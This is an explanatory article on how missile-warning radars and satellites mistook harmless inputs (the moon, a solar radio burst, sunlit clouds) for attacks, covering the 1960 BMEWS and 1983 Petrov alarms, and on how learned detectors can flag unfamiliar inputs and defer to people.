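# Harmless inputs that threat detection systems were never designed for, and how AI systems can recognise them and defer

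## How a threat detection system decides, and what its specification leaves out

A threat detection system is a set of sensors, computers and procedures that people use to learn of an attack while there is still time to respond. Examples include missile-warning satellites, air-defence radars, submarine-hunting sonar and the cameras that guard airports against drones. Each has to report attacks and ignore everything else, and the second task is harder because nobody can list everything that should be ignored. Since the early Cold War, such systems have reported missiles, bombers, drones and submarines when the cause was the moon, sunlight, birds or fish.

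A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, whatever the cause. A benign input is a harmless thing that reaches the sensor, such as an echo from the moon. Most benign inputs cause no trouble, but some do because the designers overlooked them, misjudged them or could not tell them apart from real threats. These inputs now matter for artificial intelligence too, since many newer detectors learn from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Whether engineers can build a detector that flags an input it was never designed for, and passes the case to someone else instead of guessing, depends on how the system reaches its verdicts.

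### From signal to alarm

A threat detection system starts with a physical measurement. *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (Turner, 1969), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (a research centre that advises the Pentagon), calls the attack or some part of it an "event" and the sensor's response to it a "signature". An infrared satellite measures heat radiation, and a radar measures the strength and delay of a returning radio pulse. Neither detects a missile directly, so the system has to infer from the signature whether there is one.

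Sensors also deliver noise, so the processing equipment discards signals below a set level, called the detection threshold. A low threshold lets in more noise and harmless objects, while a high one risks missing a launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, called this balance "a continuing problem".

A single detection shows little more than an object's presence, so computers link successive detections into a track, the path of one object. From the track they estimate the object's speed, where it came from and where it will come down.

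The system then classifies what it has sensed. The American satellites of 1980 compared each infrared signature with signatures previously recorded from Soviet missiles, but Hart and Goldwater noted that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar in the infrared. The system must also judge whether a missile is a threat, because most missile launches threaten nobody. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011 that may since have lapsed. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, quotes its division of the work into detection (picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from the background), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens US interests, from evidence such as direction and location) and notification (sending the result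 to command centres). A foreign test missile heading for an empty stretch of ocean should be detected as a launch but judged no threat at the discrimination step.

The system then has to decide when to send a warning. Turner worked through a hypothetical system that must warn of 20 or more missiles launched within five minutes. It counts the detections from the last five minutes and sends a warning when the count reaches 11. Turner chose that threshold by assuming a 70 per cent chance of detecting each missile and requiring a 95 per cent chance of warning. If false detections arrive independently at 10 an hour, the system gives a false warning about once in 600 years. At 20 an hour it gives three every two years, and at 50 an hour roughly 3,000 a year.

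The count is just as sensitive to mistakes in linking detections. Several sensors may respond to one natural phenomenon, and the computers should merge these responses into one event. In Turner's example, 20.6 false detections an hour produce two false warnings a year if they all come singly, 149 if they all come in pairs and more than 1,000 if they all come in threes. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why a single harmless source that produces many detections at once is much more dangerous than the same amount of scattered noise.

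People make the final assessment. In 1980 the American system had three levels of conference for this. A missile display conference connected the duty officers of the main command posts. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but none had ever been held. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) described how the command director at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, contacted sensor sites around the world while the conference assembled, then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. Warning units still work within an integrated "tactical warning and attack assessment" system, according to a U.S. Space Force (2022) directive.

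### What a specification is

A threat detection system's specification is a written or learned description of which inputs the system must report as threats and which it must ignore. In conventional software, the specification is a document separate from the program. *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, gives a toy example. A specification requires a program to take a number C and produce two numbers, A and B, whose product is C. A programmer writes the program and proves that it always meets the specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the answer is useless because the specification didn't exclude 1. Smith argued that such a proof shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other. It doesn't show that either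 fits the world, and he argued that there was no theory of that relationship.

A warning system's written specification is mostly a set of numbers and lists. Turner's hypothetical one requires at least 20 minutes' notice, allows two false warnings a year, and permits at most a 10 per cent chance of a warning when five or fewer peaceful launches occur within five minutes. Turner knew that some natural phenomena could imitate a launch, but his specification only limits how often they may cause a warning and doesn't name any. The 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes does name some, listing the background as aurora, solar glare, interference, "etc.", together with the known satellites. A program cannot interpret "etc." as an experienced officer can. The instruction also states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

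Smith thought the gap was unavoidable, because any model of the world has to leave most of the world out to be usable. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin disputed much of this in *Limiting Program Verification*. He argued that some descriptions are exact as far as they go, and that engineers can prove that some systems, such as a chip that does arithmetic, meet their requirements. But he agreed that requirements are the likely weak point between what designers intend and what they get. The disagreement matters less than it sounds for a radar pointed at the open sky, because very little of what reaches its antenna can be specified as exactly as arithmetic.

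A trained model learns its decision logic from data instead of having a developer code it (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*). Engineers collect recordings or images, label each one ("drone", "bird", "aircraft") and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The examples and labels replace the written list, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats training data as an encoding of the system's requirements.

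A learned specification can omit the same things as a written one. The forum post *The Moonrise Problem* makes this argument about nuclear warning systems, for which real examples of an attack barely exist and engineers would have to invent them. People who forget the moon when they write a rule will also forget it when they invent training data. Recorded data partly solve this problem. A few months of radar recordings will contain moonrises whether or not anybody thought of them, but will probably not contain events that happen once in ten years.

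### The closed world

Both kinds of specification normally rest on the closed-world assumption, which is that every input will be one of the things on the list. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard example of a model trained on cats and dogs and built as though no other classes existed. Most neural-network classifiers build this assumption into their last step, softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one. As *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) points out, this divides the whole space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes. If the cat-and-dog model is given a photograph of a teapot, it splits all the probability between cat and dog, leaving none for "neither". It can also strongly favour one of them. According to *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), networks conventionally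 assign unknown classes to known ones with confidence.

Adding a class called "other" helps a system handle inputs like the examples engineers collect for it, but those examples cannot cover every unknown class because the number of such classes is unlimited.

Hand-written rules use a default to cover every possible input. An input that meets the conditions for a missile is classified as a missile, and anything else is ignored. Smith gives the everyday example of a traffic light with a metal detector under the road. A bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector, so the lights operate as if the road were empty. In a warning system, this default is mostly useful because it ignores countless harmless things that nobody listed. The system makes a mistake in the rare case where a harmless input meets the conditions for a threat.

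### Unlisted, wrongly modelled and overlapping inputs

A benign input can defeat a specification in three ways.

- An unlisted input is one that the specification does not mention at all. The moon is the usual example: the warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported its echo as missiles in 1960, and on Smith's account the designers had not predicted it.
- A wrongly modelled input is one that the designers foresaw but described incorrectly or incompletely, like the sunlight on clouds behind the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983.
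- An overlapping input is well known and still gives the sensor much the same signal as a threat. Every radar engineer knows about birds, and a bird can still resemble a small drone.

Classifying a real case requires finding out what the system's designers knew, and the historical record does not always show this. The effort is worthwhile because different kinds of cases need different remedies. The remedy that machine-learning researchers have studied most works by measuring how unfamiliar an input is.

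An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data used to train or calibrate a model. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those above a threshold. A flag means that the model's output for that input should be trusted less than usual. It does not indicate whether the object is dangerous.

A system can sometimes recognise an unlisted input by its unfamiliarity, since nothing like it appears in the training data. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) reports that one measure of unfamiliarity may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, and attributes the failure to this overlap rather than to a flaw in the measure. Whether a wrongly modelled input looks unfamiliar depends on what the designers got wrong. An unusually bright reflection will look strange if they misjudged how bright reflections could get, but if they misjudged only how often or from what angle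 reflections would occur, each individual measurement may look ordinary.

This method can't reliably flag inputs that fit more than one known class. Birds and drones are both common in the training data, so a bird that resembles a drone isn't unusual relative to that data, and a better measure of strangeness won't flag it. The model may still be uncertain in another sense, giving bird and drone nearly equal probabilities, and engineers can use that. But this uncertainty arises because the signal fits two known classes, not because it fits none, and more data of the same sort may not resolve it. Measuring a different property of the object usually helps.

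Hodge and colleagues divide the problem differently, by where the gap arose, and use traffic signs as their example. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions that engineers designed a European-market car to handle. A rare European sign is within those conditions but appears in too few training images. A third sign may be in the training data, but the model may still have failed to learn it. This last possibility has no counterpart in a written list, and it means that a trained detector can mishandle a benign input that its designers foresaw and recorded.

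When an input is in doubt, the system can defer instead of choosing between "threat" and "no threat". Deferring means withholding a verdict and passing the case to another sensor, another system or a person. Hodge and colleagues list human intervention and a safe fallback among the actions that an out-of-distribution (OOD) flag may trigger, and they warn that designers have to plan for these actions in the architecture from the start. Deferral is older than machine learning. A missile display conference, for example, was a way of deferring to officers.

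### Faults inside the system

Many false alarms involve no benign input. Hart and Goldwater listed the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, of which two followed detections of real objects and two followed errors within the warning system. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body close to falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes the same event. On 9 November, someone inadvertently fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computers. According to the National Security Archive, this got the national security adviser out of bed and nearly led him to call the President. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, one of which produced an unusual prediction of the area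 under threat. On 3 June, a faulty chip in a communications device randomly replaced zeros with twos in the part of a message that gave the number of incoming missiles.

Only the rocket body was a harmless outside object that the system mistook for an attack. The sensor worked and detected a real object. In the chip case, the sensors had detected nothing, and officers recognised the error because the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different displays. A harmless input may produce none of these clues. It enters through the sensors at the start of the chain, so every display can agree and the data may form a coherent track.

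Hardware failures and faulty requirements need different repairs. After a chip failed in June 1980, NORAD added error-checking codes to its messages and a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. These measures catch corrupted messages, but they would have let the Mount Hebo report through unchanged. In Ladkin's terms, the chip was a hardware failure, whereas a harmless input that meets the written conditions for an attack exposes a fault in the requirements, even when every component works as intended.

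An OOD detector can still catch some internal faults, depending on where they occur. Hodge and colleagues count blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts among the causes of unfamiliar data, because such faults alter what reaches the model. The detector can't catch a chip that fails after the model has delivered its output. It would very likely also miss a training tape, because the tape's makers designed it to resemble an attack and a detector calibrated on simulated attacks would classify it as familiar.

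## The moon and the sun in missile-warning radar

The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three radar sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. An official historian recorded both what the Air Force asked for and what later set off the alarms, so the two can be compared.

### The 1957 requirement

Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Defense Command, summarises the requirement that the Air Force issued on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The Air Force wanted a network that worked at all hours and in all weather and resisted jamming (deliberate radio interference). The network also had to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary does not mention the moon.

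The original document might have said more than this summary does, but people who later wrote about the system thought its designers had overlooked the moon. McManus (1996), a former technician at the Greenland site, wrote in *BMEWS* that the engineers had "apparently not considered" that their beams would reach the moon and come back. Newspapers had already reported in January 1946 that the US Army had bounced a radar signal off the moon, an experiment that IEEE Milestones, an engineering history programme, describes as a public sensation. The moon is therefore an unlisted input in the strict sense, because radar engineers knew about the echo but, as far as the record shows, nobody put it into the requirement.

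The Air Force also had recent evidence that many harmless things can trigger an Arctic radar. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes a 1958 test of the older radar line that watched for bombers. One type of radar raised some 9,750 alarms, and assessors judged only 14 per cent of them genuine. The suspected causes included clouds, ice floes and electronic interference.

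The Air Force then dropped some of the planned protection to stay under a ceiling of $822.7 million. It cut the search radars from three beams to two and opened the first site, at Thule in Greenland, without any tracking radar. A search radar sweeps a fixed area, while a tracking radar follows one object across the sky. Ray lists reducing false alarms as one purpose of the tracking radar. Thule's first tracking radar was not complete until July 1961.

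Each search radar had a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, which sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, "seconds later" according to Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960). The radar would measure its position and velocity at each crossing. Because the missile's engines would have stopped by then, computers could work out its whole path from those measurements, including where and when it would land. This gave about 15 minutes' warning, which became the standard for the bombers that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US nuclear bomber and missile force, kept ready on the ground.

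### Moonrise on 5 October 1960

Thule began initial operations on 1 October 1960, while RCA, the main contractor, was still calibrating and testing it. Four days later the moon rose in front of the radars, and the alarm at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado went to level five, the highest at the time. Ray records that the radars registered an object crossing the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper fan. No impact prediction followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

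Wainstein and colleagues give much the same account but mention echoes in only one of the fans. They add that SAC also treated the alarm as false and a later investigation identified the moon as the cause.

Neither history explains why the computers predicted no impact. The slow climb is a likely reason, since no missile in free flight takes even 20 minutes to get from one fan to the other. The real interval may have been longer, because at Thule's latitude the moon climbs by about 3.4 degrees an hour at most and needs roughly an hour to pass from the middle of the lower fan to the middle of the upper one. Ray's 20-minute figure may be imprecise, or the moon's echo may have been strong enough to register at the edge of the upper beam.

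### How a distant echo can look near

A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. An echo from a missile 3,000 nautical miles away (about 5,560 kilometres), the greatest range that Electronics World gives for these radars, takes only 0.037 seconds. That difference ought to make confusion impossible. But a simple pulse radar measures the time since its most recent pulse, and if all the pulses are identical, the receiver cannot tell which of them produced a given echo. The range it shows is therefore

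apparent range = (c/2) × (delay mod T)

where c is the speed of light, T is the interval between pulses, and "delay mod T" is what remains of the delay after subtracting as many whole intervals as possible. The division by two is there because the pulse travels out and back.

Suppose the radar sends 27 pulses a second, about the fastest rate at which an echo from 3,000 nautical miles can return before the next pulse leaves. The interval T is then 37 milliseconds, and the longest range the radar can measure without ambiguity is 5,552 kilometres. At its average distance of 384,400 kilometres, the moon returns an echo after 2.564 seconds. That time contains 69 whole intervals, which account for 383,068 kilometres. The radar shows the remaining 1,332 kilometres as the moon's range, well inside the region it watches for missiles. The moon's distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over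 a month, so on other days the same radar could show it at any range from zero to 5,552 kilometres.

Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had managed the project, said the reflections looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles. It added that the radars had "worked up to every specification", which was also true of Smith's program that returned 1 and 14.

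RCA's engineers solved the problem by making pulses distinguishable by frequency. McManus describes a modification called the "Moon Gater", which shifted the receivers' frequency every one and a half seconds. Operators switched it on when they expected a moonrise in their sector. He mentions only the receivers, but the transmitters must have shifted too, or the change would have affected near and far echoes alike. A missile's echo returns within 0.037 seconds, when the receiver is nearly always still tuned to its frequency, whereas the moon's echo returns after at least one shift, when the receiver is tuned to a different one.

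The cycle needs at least three frequencies, because a pulse sent more than 0.44 seconds into one period returns two shifts later, when a receiver alternating between two frequencies would be back on the pulse's original frequency. McManus recalls that the receivers ran slightly out of tune while the Gater was on, and that the lights in the monitoring room routinely turned yellow, the colour for a marginal component.

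### What the data already showed

According to McManus, the angles, speeds and Doppler readings from the moon "did not fit the model algorithms of a real threat". (Doppler is the change in an echo's frequency that shows how fast an object is approaching.) He says there were so many echoes that they still overwhelmed the computers and triggered thousands of warnings to NORAD.

He probably heard about the alarm from others, because he worked on the tracking radar, whose construction began only that month. His account also conflicts with Ray's. He says NORAD shut the doors of its bunker in Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, whereas Ray places the operations centre of 1960 in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base.

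But the geometry supports his technical point. At moonrise, the Earth's rotation and the moon's own motion bring the moon and Thule together at less than 200 metres a second, while a long-range missile travels at several kilometres a second. The flood of returns is also plausible. The moon's visible edge is about 1,700 kilometres farther away than its nearest point, so the moon's echo is spread over as much as 11.6 milliseconds. A radar built to look for small warheads could register that echo as many objects at many ranges.

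If McManus is right, the computers already had the evidence that this was not a missile. An engineer could have written a rule that compared each object's motion with how a missile can physically move and reported any mismatch as "unknown". None of the accounts mentions such a rule. The alarm went to its highest level, and people had to notice that the impact prediction was missing.

### One cause after another

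The next false alarms came from the site itself. Ray traces them to electrical interference from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. These alarms involved only one fan, and NORAD's staff again took no undue action. The Air Force fitted interference suppressors to the vehicles and confined the signal generators to screened rooms.

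Then satellites and their fragments began to set off both fans, at Thule and at the Alaskan site, which was still under test. They were a harder case than the moon because they were nearby objects in free flight at speeds comparable to a missile's. Satellites had also barely existed when the Air Force wrote its requirement, with only two in orbit in early November 1957, so even a complete list of benign inputs would have been out of date before the radars were finished. In July 1961 engineers installed a modification at both sites which, according to Ray, stopped satellite data from causing false alarms.

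Ray concludes that by January 1962 the network had "encountered and resolved" the false-alarm problem. This may well be true of the causes that had already appeared. But engineers found each cause only after it set off a false alarm, and each repair dealt with that cause alone. A repair at one radar also didn't necessarily protect the others. A rocket body set off the Mount Hebo alarm in 1979, 18 years after the satellite fix at Thule.

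### Calm or panic

Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts of how people reacted to the moon describe a calm check of the system, while others describe panic. He also writes that the warning came with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure that neither official history gives.

Accounts differ just as much on how many missiles the radar signalled. Fryklund's *4-Minute Nightmare* (Washington Star, 1962) reports one, while *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News) reports dozens. Ray and Wainstein's team give no number.

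Time described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960* reproduces a wilder version from a popular book, in which crews scrambled aircraft and fuelled missiles. The book mistakenly calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", the name of a radio network in Alaska. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* credits the NORAD officer Roy Slemon with calling off the alert because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev was there for a session of the United Nations, so somebody may have reasoned this way, but the official histories mention only the missing impact points.

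The calm version has better support. It comes from writers who had access to military records and wrote for classified readerships, so they had little need to reassure the public. A command's own historian may still have wanted to flatter the command, however. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also says that staff quickly understood the report to be false. Fryklund, writing only 18 months after the event, gives an account between the two versions, in which SAC "responded quickly" but stopped well short of war.

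His main subject was a different alarm, which may have influenced later stories about the moon. Late in 1961, SAC simultaneously lost contact with the BMEWS sites and the air-defence headquarters in Colorado. It sent its alert bombers to the runways, where half the bomber force stood ready within 12½ minutes. The fault was at a single point through which all the supposedly separate communication lines ran.

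The other two BMEWS sites were not yet operating at the time of the moon alarm, so they could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack, although some retellings have NORAD noticing that they had not confirmed it. Ray dates the start of initial operations at Clear, Alaska, to 30 September 1961, while Wainstein's team puts it in June of that year. Builders did not start work at Fylingdales in England until late 1960, and the site began operating in September 1963. The officers on duty had to judge the alarm from Thule's data and whatever they knew about the world outside.

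### The solar radio burst of 23 May 1967

The sun can disturb a radar through the radio waves it emits, without reflecting the radar's signal. When these waves enter the receiver, they raise the noise level and hide the echoes, as deliberate jamming does.

*The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) describes how officers mistook solar radio interference for jamming. On 23 May 1967, a large sunspot group produced three flares within a few hours. The accompanying radio bursts caused interference from 0.01 to 9 gigahertz, including at the BMEWS frequency of 440 megahertz. An observatory in Massachusetts recorded 373,000 solar flux units (one unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre per hertz) at 606 megahertz, the largest burst observed until then. Nobody was measuring at 440 megahertz, but Knipp and colleagues consider it "virtually certain" that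 the burst was extremely strong there too.

A rough calculation suggests that an antenna with a collecting area of 1,000 square metres, much smaller than a BMEWS reflector, would receive more than a million times the thermal noise of a room-temperature receiver if it pointed at a burst of 100,000 units. This assumes that the antenna picks up only half the power because of the waves' polarisation. In late May the Arctic sun hardly sets, and it spends hours low in the sky, where the BMEWS beams pointed. Knipp and colleagues calculate that the sun was in view of all three sites late in the day by Universal Time, and that the Thule radar was particularly well aligned with it.

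The interference looked hostile to the people watching. An attacker would want to blind the warning radars first, and Knipp and colleagues write that commanders regarded full-scale jamming as a potential act of war. The Air Force had prepared for jamming from the start, asking for countermeasures in 1957 and adding equipment such as noise monitors after tests in 1961. The interference also reached sites in Alaska, Greenland and England on the same day, which either a source high above the Earth or a coordinated attack could explain. Tensions were already high, with fighting in Vietnam and a war approaching in the Middle East.

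The moon had been an unlisted input, but the sun was already known to interfere with radar. During the Second World War, radar operators had reported "enemy jamming" that turned out to be solar noise. By 1967 the Air Force's weather service was running a network of solar observers to support NORAD, partly because the sun and the aurora had interfered with some of its radars. The burst is better described as an overlapping input, since strong noise could come from either the sun or a jammer, and its unprecedented strength made the innocent explanation harder to believe. The Air Force had the relevant knowledge, but not everyone who had to act on the alarm shared it. According to a 1995 presentation quoted by Knipp and colleagues, agencies outside the weather service "were not aware of the space environmental factors" and made uninformed decisions.

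A small forecasting unit supplied the missing explanation. It had opened in the autumn of 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and later moved into NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex to be near the commanders. The noise in the radar receivers was not enough to identify the cause, but the unit's staff also received reports from solar observatories, whose telescopes could show that a huge flare was in progress. On 23 May they used these reports to persuade senior NORAD officers that the sun was the likely cause.

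The burst is much better documented than how close the bombers came to taking off. Several observatories recorded the burst, but the account of the alert rests on memorial tributes to the forecasters' commander, the memories of some of Knipp's co-authors, and the 1995 presentation, which mentions a "near incident" without describing it. Earth magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* reports that no detailed accounts exist of what each air base did, though some crews seem to have reached the runway.

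Knipp and colleagues also argue that launching the bombers would have been especially dangerous, because crews had orders to complete the mission unless clearly recalled, and the disturbed radio conditions might have made recall impossible. Two earlier descriptions of the procedure conflict with this account. Fryklund wrote that bombers would turn back unless they received a further order to proceed, and Wainstein's team describes a similar system, in which SAC could launch bombers without committing them to strike. Under such a rule, the bombers would have turned back in a radio blackout, though a mass launch could still have alarmed the Soviet Union.

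The Air Force expanded its solar forecasting after 1967, but the sun kept disturbing its radars. On 15 July 2002 forecasters saw a strong flare and warned a military space unit. A NORAD radar site then confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning that radio noise from the sun had appeared on its screens as several approaching targets.

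## Sunlight on clouds, gas fires and a double flash seen by satellites

A radar can detect a missile only after it has climbed above the horizon. A satellite with an infrared sensor can detect it sooner, because the hot gas from its engines forms a plume that radiates strongly in the infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that the Soviet Union hoped satellites would extend its warning of an attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. But the sun, whose radio noise had interfered with the radars, also causes problems for these satellites, because sunlight reflected from clouds can look like a plume.

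### Plumes and background light

Clouds and snow reflect sunlight at infrared wavelengths too, so in daylight a plume appears against a bright background. American and Soviet designers reduced that background in different ways.

The American satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP) scanned the Earth below every ten seconds from geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite keeps pace with the planet's rotation. By the middle of 1973 the first four had detected 1,014 missile launches, according to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*. Their sensors respond to a narrow band of wavelengths that water vapour absorbs. Sunlight reflected off a low cloud passes through the vapour twice, so little of it reaches the satellite. A missile soon rises above most of the vapour, so its plume stays visible. The filter works less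 well on tall thunderclouds because their tops can also stand above most of the vapour, as the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden points out in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008).

The Soviet system, Oko ("eye"), relied on the viewing angle. Its satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, so a missile five or ten miles up appeared against the black of space. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that light from clouds or snow near the edge passes through a lot of atmosphere, which weakens it.

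Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that a satellite could detect a missile's plume against space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, measured from the point where the missile's engines stop. Each satellite's long, narrow orbit kept it in this position for about six hours a day, so a continuous watch needed at least four satellites.

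Computers on the ground analysed the data to determine whether there had been a launch. Each satellite also carried smaller telescopes, which probably gave the operators a wide-angle picture to check against the computers' result.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellites' control centre, south of Moscow, when an alarm sounded shortly after midnight. The computer had reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five launches, and the warning rose to "missile attack". Podvig (2025) recounts in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault.

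According to the reconstruction by Forden, Podvig and Postol, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was lined up with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun, in that order, just as the alarm went off. The satellite was high above northern Europe, where it was night. It was still day at Malmstrom, which had the main field of American long-range missiles.

Clouds usually reflect sunlight diffusely, scattering it in every direction, so any one observer receives only a little of it. In specular reflection, a surface acts as a mirror and sends most of the light one way. Forden and colleagues argue that near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that clouds sent a specular reflection into the sensor. High clouds would have made it brighter, since there is less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds reflected the sunlight,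 the computer would have reported one launch after another.

Forden and colleagues infer that there were high clouds. They call this a "guess", write "if there were indeed high clouds", and cite no weather record for Malmstrom that day.

The alignment cannot have been exact either. Just after midnight in Moscow it was early afternoon in Montana, and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon at Malmstrom, by a simple calculation. The satellite was on the opposite side of the sky, and no more than 12 degrees up if it was in position to detect plumes. A level mirror at Malmstrom would have reflected the sunlight well above the satellite. To reflect it into the telescope, the cloud surfaces would have had to tilt by at least 14 degrees, which is possible on the uneven top of a large cloud but not on a flat, level sheet.

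Separate evidence suggests that sunlight of some kind caused the alarm. A high-level commission investigated it for the Soviet defence minister and, Podvig writes, reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in "difficult lighting conditions". Podvig had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any documents on Soviet accidents are available. Even so, the evidence for sunlight is fairly good, and considerably better than the evidence for mirror-like clouds over one base in Montana.

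### What the designers had foreseen

The designers had anticipated sunlight and chose the grazing view partly to reduce its effect. They also planned for satellites in nine orbits, although four would have been enough for a continuous watch. According to Podvig's history, the main reason was that if several satellites watched the same area, direct sunlight or reflections off clouds were unlikely to blind them all at once. Seven satellites were working in September 1983.

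But this precaution was against blinding, in which glare hides a real launch, whereas on 26 September the glare looked like launches that had not happened. A second satellite prevents that mistake only if the software or the crew waits for both satellites to report a launch, and no such rule appears in these accounts.

If Forden and colleagues are right, the designers modelled reflected sunlight wrongly, expecting a shallow viewing angle to reduce it. A shallow angle does reduce diffuse reflection, but when the reflection is specular it can greatly increase the light that reaches the sensor. Writing alone, Forden was less sure, finding it "hard to know" whether the effect was totally unexpected. He suggested that the alignment may have occurred for the first time since the system entered service the year before.

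Podvig's launch records make that suggestion doubtful. Soviet satellites had been in position to watch the American missile bases since early 1981, and Cosmos 1382 had been in orbit since June 1982. That satellite had already passed through at least one September equinox, with no known alarm of this kind. The alarm probably required the right clouds as well. If so, training data drawn from everything the satellites recorded before September 1983 would have included plenty of sunlit clouds, but perhaps no reflection like this one.

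### Petrov's reasons

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Petrov recognised a reflection. He judged the alarm false without knowing what had caused it.

The satellite picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year, and he had heard repeatedly that the United States would open a war with a massive strike. Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". The system was new and had given false alarms before. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Petrov also told the Washington Post of "a funny feeling in my gut", as Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports.

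These reasons were not equally reliable. The picture and the radars gave evidence about what was in the sky, but the argument from five missiles rested on an assumption about American strategy and applied only because the computer had reported so few. Forden thinks that if the reflections had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake.

Podvig disagrees, arguing that Soviet forces did not plan at that time to fire on a warning alone. At most, the leadership would have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but launched nothing. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He concludes that writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger, and that other officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false if Petrov had not.

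The two also differ on what Petrov did. Forden says he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. In Podvig's account, the computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Podvig's version is more likely, since it fits what he found about how the system normally handled alarms. In that version, Petrov could not suppress the computer's report and could only add his own judgement to it.

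### A second viewing angle

In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched another early-warning satellite, Cosmos 1546, which by May was in geosynchronous orbit above the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues treat the launch as a response to the alarm. They argue that at least one view of the missile fields would always be free of reflections if the system had two very different viewing angles. They add that engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such events.

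Podvig's history raises doubts about both the guarantee and the motive. The new satellite was of the same type as the others and viewed the missile fields at the same grazing angle, so direct sunlight and cloud reflections could blind it too. Its advantage was that it viewed Montana from the east, from above the equator, whereas Cosmos 1382 had viewed it from the north-north-east. A cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite will rarely reflect it towards the other at the same moment, so two views make a shared error much less likely, although they do not rule it out.

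The Soviet Union had planned to watch from geosynchronous orbit before the alarm. In 1981 it applied for seven positions there, and it planned to start using four of them in 1982. It intended the positions for a newer type of satellite that was not yet ready, and the alarm may have persuaded the military to launch an older type in the meantime.

### The same reflection in an American image

American satellites can also pick up mirror-like reflections from clouds. In his 2008 post, Forden examined an image of a rocket climbing from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, taken on 14 November 2006 by a sensor of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the successor to DSP. Low clouds near the edge of the Earth shine much more brightly than the clouds in a similar image from June 2008, even though the sensor took the later image at local noon. Forden attributes this to the sun, the Earth and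 the satellite being almost exactly in line in 2006. The 2006 image dates from more than seven weeks after the equinox, so such reflections are not limited to the weeks around it.

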